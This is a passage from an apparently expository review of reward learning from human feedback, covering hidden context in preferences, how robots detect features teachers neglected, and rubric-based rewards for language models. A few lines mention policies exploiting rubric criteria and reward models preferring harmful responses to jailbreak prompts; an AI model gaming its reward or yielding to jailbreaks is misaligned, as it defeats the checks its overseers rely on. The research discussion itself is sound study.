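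The training had less reliable effects on the rewards learned from those choices. Data from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal policies more often, but data from people trained to add up rewards led to comparatively poor ones. When people trained in the delivery game moved to a different game, those taught to add up rewards still partly did so, while training in regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and note that untrained people were already fairly close to the regret model. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. The main training experiment had only ten people per group, and its significance tests compared individual answers rather than people, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

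The choice between these models matters little in most chatbot training, where people compare complete answers and each answer counts as one decision. It would matter more if people compared parts of a long conversation, since a clarifying question may be a good decision even if it has not yet produced anything useful.

### Choices that depend on something the model cannot see

A reward model can also lack an input that influenced the evaluator. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the feeding task, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had that information. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the problem lay in learning the reward.

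Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing or the instructions they followed. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States.

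Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point when the answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average when the answer mentions it. But if each person picks the answer that is better for them, 80% choose the one that leaves the grant out, and a reward model trained on those choices without information about users' incomes gives the answer mentioning it a lower score.

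No algorithm could fix this using the same data. If low-income users gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would be worth −0.4 on average, but users would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the average value when there is hidden context. The standard method instead ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ when an option matters a great deal to a minority.

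One proposed way to detect hidden context uses a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The test statistic is r², the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs explain. On the Anthropic dataset, where people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, one version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer can therefore compare datasets using one version, but can't tell from a single value that context is missing, or from a low value which context it is.

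Hidden context can also affect safety. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of test pairs built from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. With the better version, scoring each response by the low end of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This pessimistic score helps because it penalises responses on which the two standards disagree.

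Recording the context is a more direct solution. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, models each user with different weights on a shared set of learned features. This method requires knowing which choices came from the same user.

Pooling different people's choices can hide a real pattern or create a spurious one. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) consider users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model may then learn that specialised questions call for jargon, even when a patient asks them. Assigning prompts to people at random removes this bias, because the prompt no longer depends on who is judging. If that isn't practical, developers can record people's expertise and estimate preferences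 separately for experts and non-experts, as long as both groups judge a similar range of questions.

### What existing datasets can measure

Developers can check what a dataset distinguishes before training on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate measurable preferences, which concern features that vary within pairs, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict people's choices. Their method has three steps:

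1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two embeddings in each pair.
2. Ask a language model to describe each of the 32 latents, and keep the descriptions that predict when the latent is active on new pairs.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, adjusting for the difference in length.

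The preference datasets PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values, but had them compare different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model told to express diverse values, and differ more in content. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer optimism to criticism would learn more from Community Alignment, however many comparisons PRISM contains.

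The expressed preferences also differ between datasets. The table shows the average change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public chatbot comparison site | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19% |
| Anthropic | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% |
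| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured such differences separately and found that people favoured politeness in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets, but not in general arena data. If developers combine datasets like these, the source of each comparison becomes hidden context. Annotators in the Anthropic data favour deflecting unethical requests, while LMArena users vote against refusals, so a model trained on both will learn a compromise between the two standards unless its inputs indicate which one applies.

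This short list of features achieves, on average, 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, with about four features active per pair. When people had written down why they made a choice, at least one active feature matched their reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features. But Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the choices. For example, answers that emphasise sustainability may also recommend more expensive options, and people may be rejecting the price rather than the sustainability.

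They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method therefore cannot show whether a dataset separates correctness from citations. To find out, someone would have to label both features and check how each differs between the two responses in a pair.

### Data that would separate the features

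Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a developer can predict choices between answers nobody has compared. The features must capture everything that affects the reward, and no unrecorded factor may influence both which answers people see and how they judge them. Every combination of features must also have some chance of appearing in the data, which rules out perfectly correlated features.

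These conditions are sufficient whatever form the reward takes, but they are hard to meet. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of answer and over a million ordered pairs of kinds. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, ten kinds of pair can be enough, provided that no feature's differences across those pairs are a weighted sum of the other features' differences. But the developer then has to be right that the reward is a weighted sum. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so a single weight for conciseness would be wrong.

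The simplest way to separate known features is to use pairs that differ in only one of them, as counterfactual tests do. Asking several people about the same pair, or the same person several times, also helps by showing how large a preference is. Clips that end at different times can reveal whether each extra step raises or lowers the total reward, which clips of equal length may not reveal.

People can also say which features influenced them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks users to compare individual features as well as whole examples, and uses their descriptions to infer which features are irrelevant. Someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape is probably indifferent to its weight. That remark can replace many comparisons between mushrooms that differ in all three.

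Collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour is less dependable, although it adds behaviour missing from the original data. Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten new runs with one another and with the earlier runs, then updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed poorly. More carefully chosen comparisons might have worked better, but the itch-scratching robot improved when it received a new feature, and a choice between two runs can convey a feature only indirectly.

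## How can a learner ask people about features it lacks?

A robot that does not compute the distance from a cup to a laptop needs a new feature, while a robot whose teacher paid little attention to that distance needs only a better estimate of the distance's weight in the reward. Either robot has to detect what it lacks before it can ask a useful question.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

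A person who dislikes the path of a robot arm can push it onto a better one, and the robot can treat the push as evidence about its feature weights. This goes wrong if the person was pushing because of something the robot does not compute. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, therefore have the robot check first whether its known features can explain the push, using a test that Bobu and others published in 2020. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amounts. Its confidence in its feature list is

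β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where ‖a‖ is the strength of the person's push and ‖a*‖ is the strength of the gentlest equivalent. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. Otherwise it adjusts the weights it already has.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and a person pushes the arm with 3 units of force downward and 4 units sideways, away from a laptop. The squared strength of this push is 25. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as far, with a squared strength of 9. The gap between the two is 16, so the confidence is proportional to 1/16. If the person had pushed down just as hard but only half a unit sideways, the gap would have been 0.25 and the confidence 64 times higher. Without the test, the robot would conclude from the first push that the person wants the cup lower, and would carry it low over the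 laptop.

For a full demonstration, the robot instead estimates β together with the weights, using a model where the probability of a path is proportional to exp(β × reward). If no weights give the demonstrated path a higher reward than the alternatives, the estimate of β is low, as it would be for someone moving the arm at random.

The test's main weakness is that a clumsy teacher and a missing feature both lower β. The test can also miss a feature that changes along with a known one. If the person lifts the arm straight up to get the cup away from a hot stove, height explains the push completely, and the robot concludes that the person likes the cup to be high.

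### Indifference or inattention

It is harder to detect that a teacher has neglected a feature on the robot's list, because the robot can always explain the teaching by giving that feature a small weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study this problem for demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the task. They model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

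P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is its weight in the person's true reward, and βᵢ is the attention the person gives it while demonstrating. The formula contains weight and attention only as a product, so a person who cares about the laptop (θ = 2) but doesn't attend to it (β = 0) produces the same distribution of paths as one who attends carefully (β = 1) but doesn't care (θ = 0). Likewise, a weight of 2 with an attention of 0.5 produces the same distribution as a weight of 1 with an attention of 1.

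More demonstrations of the same kind cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just isn't paying attention to it. The usual method assumes that people pay equal attention to every feature, so it treats neglect as a low weight. Asking the person to concentrate on the laptop should separate the two cases, because it raises β. If the person does care about the laptop, the new demonstrations will show it.

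The method of Merker and colleagues has five steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this variance with the variance expected from a teacher who optimises the feature and from one who ignores it.
3. Find the most probable set of neglected features.
4. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
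5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, assuming low attention to the neglected features in the original batch and high attention to them in the new one. For the other features, the assumption is reversed.

Step 1 relies on the idea that people who are trying to control a feature keep it at similar values each time. But some features naturally vary more than others, so a variance can't be interpreted on its own. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate teachers who optimise every possible subset of the features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated teacher and calculate the variances. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when the teacher optimises it and one for when the teacher does not.

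Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that the teacher neglected a particular set of features is proportional to the set's prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of each feature's variance, assuming the variances are independent given which features the teacher neglected. The invented numbers below show how this works when every set has the same prior probability.

| Feature | Likelihood of its variance if neglected, relative to if optimised | Probability that the teacher neglected it |
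|---|---|---|
| Uprightness of cup | 0.1 | 9% |
| Distance to laptop | 8 | 89% |
| Distance to person | 0.2 | 17% |
| Height above table | 0.5 | 33% |

The most probable set contains only the laptop and has a probability of 45%. The next contains the laptop and height, at 22%. The method asks about the most probable set and then proceeds as if that set were correct, although in this example it is more likely wrong than right.

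Irrelevant features also vary a lot, so the robot would waste questions on the apple and the fork. To prevent this, Merker and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, and they drop the features it rejects. This also reduces computation, since four features have 16 possible subsets and eight have 256. But they prompt the model to reject any feature whose importance is unclear, so the robot will not ask about an unusual preference.

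Variance can mislead in both directions. Merker and colleagues mention that a teacher may be unable to demonstrate how to treat an obstacle at the edge of the workspace. If the distance to that obstacle hardly changes during teaching, the low variance looks like careful control, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. A person who wants at least 30 centimetres between the cup and the laptop, and doesn't mind how much more, may produce widely varying distances while paying close attention to them. This second mistake is less serious because the robot only asks an unnecessary question.

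In simulation, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more about the features the robot asked about. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the robot learned better rewards by asking about the features it detected as neglected than by asking about random ones. The advantage remained when the teacher had neglected two features, but its size depended on which two. Neglecting a feature does not always do much damage. For example, routes that were good on the other three features were already fairly good on height above the table.

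### What people did when the robot named a feature

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Everyone learned the four objectives beforehand and gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for a demonstration without guidance, showed its current best attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the routes that the learned reward selected, as a share of the range from the worst route to the best.

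| Request | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −1.8% |
| Robot shows its attempt | −1.6% |
| Robot names the feature | +2.1% |

Naming the feature differs significantly (in the statistical sense) from the other two conditions, but this result depends on step 5. Merker and colleagues adjusted for attention only when the robot had named a feature, because only then could they justify an assumption about what people were attending to. Without the adjustment, the change in that condition was −1.7%, about the same as in the others. With the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly by telling the learner how to interpret the demonstrations, and there is less evidence that it improves the demonstrations themselves.

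People did respond when the robot asked about the distance to the person, controlling the other features less tightly. But the average distance between the mug and the person hardly changed, and it varied much more from one participant to another. Merker and colleagues suggest that some participants demonstrated a comfortable working distance while others moved as far away as they could. People cannot tell from a feature's name which aspect of it the robot needs to see.

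Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload people reported. Five of the 12 people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

### Comparisons that target the neglected feature

If the robot asks for new demonstrations, the person must again control everything at once, which they have already had trouble doing. In the sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot generate pairs of routes that differ in the neglected feature, so the person only has to choose one route from each pair.

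The robot starts from its beliefs about the weights after the original demonstrations, approximated by a normal distribution. It then treats three groups of features differently:

| Features | Starting estimate of the weight | Confidence in that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | From the demonstrations | From the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | None, so all permitted weights are equally plausible |
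| Irrelevant | 0 | Higher the more often a language model calls the feature irrelevant |

The robot asks the language model ten times whether a feature is irrelevant. If nine of the answers are yes, the robot sets the precision (inverse variance) of the feature's weight to 0.9 times the median precision of the well-taught weights. Unlike the filter in the earlier method, this lets the weight move away from zero if people's choices give enough evidence.

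The robot then asks the question it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Nearly all of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so this rule selects pairs that differ in those features without special instruction. A standard learner uses the same rule but keeps its beliefs from the demonstrations. If the teacher neglected the laptop and happened to pass close to it several times, the standard learner starts with beliefs that favor closeness and has to use its early questions to correct them.

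Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of neglected features in two simulated scenes. On average, their method beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest single gap, 30.8%, occurred after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant weights did better than the standard learner but worse than the full method, so discarding misleading beliefs about neglected features accounted for much of the gain.

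The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask people to focus on it when they choose. It then leaves every other feature out of the Bradley-Terry formula for that answer. This makes the answer easier to interpret but removes information about trade-offs. If someone judges two routes only by their distance from the laptop, the choice does not show how much extra distance would justify a tilted cup. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with these focused questions peaked early and then fell. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the others had to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned the neglected weight, but leave this to future work.

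Another 12 people tried the system, each answering ten questions per task. The corrected beliefs and the named feature each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than either alone. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, one participant did not know how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally. Participants' rankings of the four versions of the system showed no significant overall preference.

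People found choosing between routes much less physically demanding than guiding an arm, rating it 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7 in the earlier study. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The two studies also used different people.

In both user studies, the researchers supplied the correct neglected feature. In the follow-up, a simulated teacher also provided the original demonstrations. The studies are therefore evidence about how to ask people about a neglected feature, but they don't show whether the variance test can find what real teachers neglect.

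Both methods also assume a list of candidate features. If a feature is missing from the list, the learner can't calculate its variance or ask about its weight. A listed feature may also measure the wrong thing, and answers about weights can't correct that. In a kitchen demonstration with a knife, the robot measured its distance to the centre of the stove, so it could pass close to the edge and still record a comfortable distance.

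### Teaching a new feature by moving the robot

Bobu and colleagues let people teach a new feature directly with feature traces. To teach "closeness to the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is high, and moves it away until the feature is low. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, but the value must never rise along the way.

Each trace provides many comparisons, because every position should have a value at least as high as every later position. An average trace in their experiments with an expert had 31 recorded positions, which makes 465 ordered pairs. A neural network φ learns the feature by fitting

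P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a feature instead of a reward. Training also treats all starting points as ties, and all end points as ties, to encourage traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value. Ten traces give about 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 ties, but pairs from the same trace overlap heavily and contain less information than the same number of separate judgements. If a trace covers only part of the feature's range, the person can say so with percentages.

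The robot adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the push it could not explain to update the weight.

An expert taught six features to a real robot arm this way. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from the laptop, but a feature for passing between two objects was still imprecise after ten. The network also had trouble separating the intended feature from correlated measurements, so Bobu and colleagues had to train it on positions alone or orientations alone. This required someone to have already narrowed down which measurements the feature could depend on.

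In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces per feature. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks, and these errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features. When the robot lacked one feature, learned it from these novices, and used expert corrections to set the weights, its reward was more accurate than that of a network trained on expert demonstrations. When the reward was built only from the novices' features, there was no reliable advantage, probably because the errors in several features added up.

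Traces suit features that change smoothly as the arm moves. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort and may find it tedious to teach a sharp boundary. Their participants also knew which feature to teach.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People who can't name or demonstrate a feature may still recognise it. In Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), people see three behaviours and say which two are most alike. Suppose routes A and B look different but both stay well away from the laptop, while route C has almost the same shape as A but passes over the laptop. Someone who judges by what matters for the task will group A with B. The robot can then train its representation to place A closer to B than to C.

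One such answer carries at most 1.6 bits, since there are only three possible pairs, and it does not identify the feature that makes two routes alike. Similarity judgements also cannot fix the axes of the representation, because rotating all the points leaves their distances unchanged. This is a lesser problem because a weighted sum can undo a rotation, and the Bobu-Peng alignment measure ψ allows any linear translation for the same reason. A larger risk is that people group A with C because their shapes look alike. The robot would then learn a feature that people notice but do not care about.

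### Comparing one feature at a time

In the main example of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a person chooses between two mushrooms, then says which has the better colour, shape, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and training fits it to both kinds of answer together.

The person can also say which features influenced the choice. The method treats the rest as irrelevant to that choice and creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two mushrooms. If someone prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light brown one because of its colour, the method adds a comparison in which a light green mushroom beats a heavy brown one. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 1, the original comparison raises the weights on green and heavy by 0.5 each. The new comparison raises green by 0.5 and lowers heavy by 0.5. Together they give green a weight of 1 and heavy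 a weight of 0, which the original comparison could not have done alone. If the person leaves out four features in which the mushrooms differ, one answer produces 16 comparisons.

In simulations, combining both kinds of information produced accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. The advantage also appeared in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions that real people had written.

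The paper then tested the questions on 36 people, who each used an assigned reward function to answer 30 queries about mushrooms. Again, the enriched answers produced better reward models. People who compared every feature took longer and reported more frustration than people who only chose between mushrooms. People who chose and also described their reasons did not differ significantly from the choice-only group on either measure. But each group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that the descriptions took no extra effort.

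The weakest step is assuming that people don't care about the features they leave out, since Merker and colleagues built their method on the opposite concern, that people neglect things they care about. Someone may not mention that a mushroom is poisonous because they did not notice, or that a cup should be upright because it seems too obvious to say. Participants in the mushroom study had the true weights in front of them, so what they left out was usually irrelevant. As a precaution, the method swaps only the values in the two mushrooms being compared, so it does not conclude that a feature is irrelevant everywhere. A further safeguard would be to read the unmentioned features back to the person before creating any new comparisons.

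Comparing features separately also requires people to have separate preferences about them. The paper notes that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having a general preference about size or bounciness. It also notes that features are much harder to swap in text. Toxicity, for example, cannot simply be exchanged between two answers.

### Collecting reasons along with choices

Two papers from 2026 make reasons part of the training data. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two routes for an off-road robot and tick their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A network learned from 350 such comparisons to predict both the choices and the reasons. Robots trained with this learned reward added to the task's own reward reached the goal in 77.5% of trials,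 compared with 67.5% for robots trained with the task's reward alone. This comparison tests the learned reward as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

The network computes the score and the predicted reasons from the same internal layer, but through separate outputs. Training on reasons therefore tends to add information about clearance to that layer, but the score may not depend on it.

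*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to suggest reasons, so nobody has to list them in advance. The language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into about ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best predicts the results of those comparisons.

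After a person chooses between two options, the system shows what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. One version lets people keep or remove each inference, and another lets them change it on a five-step scale, which for films runs from skipping something to loving it. The system uses these answers to move its estimated weights toward the person's stated preferences.

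Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices held back from training.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
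| Adding the option to change inferences on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the −0.7. Random directions are a weak baseline, so the gain over them does not show that the names were responsible. Ten directions chosen only because the options vary most along them did about as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. The benefit of names is that people can understand the inferences and correct them. The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

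People preferred the summaries based on their corrections in every condition, including the film condition in which the corrections did not improve accuracy, so their approval does not reliably show whether a learner has found the right features. The named dimensions also account for only about 15% of the variance among the options for dilemmas and films, and 6% for chatbot responses. People could remove or change an inference about a listed dimension, but they could not add a dimension that the language model had missed.

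### How much each method asks of people

No study compares all these methods on the same task, so their advantages and drawbacks are hard to rank. The table lists what people provided in the studies that used these methods.

| Method | What people provided | Can it teach a feature the model does not compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted demonstrations | 3 per task, about 17 seconds each | No |
| Targeted comparisons | 10 per task | No |
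| Feature traces | 10 per feature | Yes, if the inputs contain it |
| Feature-level comparisons | 30, some with descriptions | No |
| Reason labels | 350 in total | No |
| Edited inferences | Up to 3 after each of 20 choices | No, beyond the dimensions found in advance |

Similarity judgements can also teach a robot a new feature from its existing inputs, but none of these methods can teach it the distance to a laptop whose position it cannot sense.

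If the robot already has the right feature, targeted comparisons seem like the best starting point, because they require little effort and performed well with real people. If the feature is missing but a person can point to it, traces give much more information per answer than similarity judgements. Asking for reasons makes more sense when the person knows why they made a choice but the developer lacks a reliable list of features.

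These studies have barely tested whether people can work out for themselves what the learner lacks. Merker and colleagues told participants the objectives in both studies, Bobu and colleagues told theirs which feature to teach, and participants in the mushroom study were given the reward function. Wojtowicz and colleagues did use people's own preferences, but a language model proposed the dimensions. The limited evidence suggests that identifying what is missing is difficult. When shown the robot arm's current attempt and asked to correct it, participants who knew all four objectives still frequently misidentified the one it had failed to learn.

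## Should the features be written down or learned?

Developers can let a network learn the features from people's comparisons, or they can name the features and have a model measure each one. The table compares four designs, starting with the least explicit.

| Design | How features enter | What people supply | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained end to end | Training finds them in the comparisons | Many comparisons | It learns spurious features, and nobody has a list of what it learned |
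| Separately scored attributes | Developers name them, and a network learns to predict a rating for each | Ratings on every attribute | An attribute's score tracks something other than its name |
| Concept bottleneck | Developers name them, and the score depends on nothing else | Comparisons overall and on each concept | It misses what no concept covers, or unnamed features leak into the concept scores |
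| Rubric applied by a language model | Someone writes criteria for each prompt | Criteria and weights, or reference answers to derive them from | It omits criteria, and the policy exploits the ones it has |

### Named attributes inside a neural network

An end-to-end reward model can pick up features that nobody named, which helps it predict choices. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench, an earlier version of the public test used for SARM. The model scored the better answer higher in 98.1% of reasoning pairs and 89.9% of difficult chat pairs.

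*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) adds named attributes to a network of this kind. Its model, ArmoRM, starts from an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on comparisons. The developers froze that network and fitted a linear layer that predicts ratings for 19 attributes. A gating network sets the weight of each attribute according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench overall and 76.8 on the difficult chat pairs.

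The underlying network is frozen, so every attribute score is a weighted sum of numbers the network already computes, and the list can only label existing features. The labels also don't make the rest of the network easier to follow. Nadaf measured how far through the layers the gap in score between a preferred and a rejected answer reached half its final size. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of comparison. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, probably because of the gating.

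A concept bottleneck is stricter, because the score can use only the named features. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Each c estimates one of ten concepts, such as correctness, verbosity or safety, and each w is a weight predicted from the prompt. ArmoRM has a similar form, but Laguna and colleagues object that some of its attributes repeat one another, that the ratings are spread unevenly across datasets, and that nobody checked whether the individual attribute scores were accurate.

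Their own model learns from two kinds of label. One records which of two answers is better overall, and the other records which is better on a particular concept. Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the method selects the labels predicted to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Over five runs, accuracy on the concepts rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, but accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

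This is a little worrying, because a score that depends on ten concepts should improve when the model measures them better. Training rewards the model for predicting both the concept labels and the preference labels, so the ten numbers may carry unnamed information that helps to predict preferences. The number labelled "correctness" would then measure something else as well. Noise in the preference labels could also explain the result. Since GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o.

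### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics go furthest toward writing features down, since each prompt can have its own list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the formula

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if a language-model judge decides that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

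One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The table applies the weights to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends the safe dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially at first | 0.7 | Yes | No |
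| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the test result | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.38** |

Answer A scores more than twice as high as answer B, although it leaves out the dose, which is what the question asked for. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall and avoids fixed weights, but it does not show how much each criterion counted.

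### Where the criteria come from

To avoid the cost of expert writers, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria from a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 per question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The best rubric reward beat a judge's direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A single list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each prompt.

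A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria. In all three rubric conditions, the judge gave a single rating.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
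| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Much of a rubric's benefit may therefore come from information about what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also provides. A weakness of the main results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models. In the earlier study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier that credited answers with many criteria they did not meet.

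Removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is bad at writing these criteria because it has to anticipate another model's mistakes.

Viswanathan and colleagues try to make those failures visible first. They generate answers of varying quality, then ask a language model to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail and to weight each item from 0 to 100. When they reviewed 50 instructions by hand, they rated these checklists more comprehensive than ones written from the instruction alone, by 82 to 74. But GPT-4o, reviewing 500 instructions, rated them less comprehensive, by 65 to 69. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the model trained with the failure-based checklists met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the model trained with the others.

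The judge scores each criterion 25 times, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check the criterion exactly, such as a required number of commas, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score. It then trains the policy on pairs of answers that differ greatly on at least one criterion.

Someone also has to choose the weights for the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers them from as few as one to eight choices an evaluator makes between answers, where each answer is better on at least one criterion. Each choice rules out some weights, and if none are left, no weighted sum of the criteria can describe the evaluator's choices. After tests on 80 evaluators, the paper concludes that weights inferred this way still need a separate check against the evaluator's judgements.

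### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training cannot be based on behaviour that the policy develops later. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria during training. A language model, o3-mini, compares the current policy's answers with those of a control policy and writes new criteria based on the differences. In their experiments, policies trained this way outperformed those trained with fixed human-written rubrics or a judge's overall rating. The evaluation used none of the new criteria, so the gain did not come just from grading the policy on its own training targets.

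This method adds missing features only if they differ between the two answers and the language model identifies them as important. If both answers omit a warning, comparing them does not show that it is missing.

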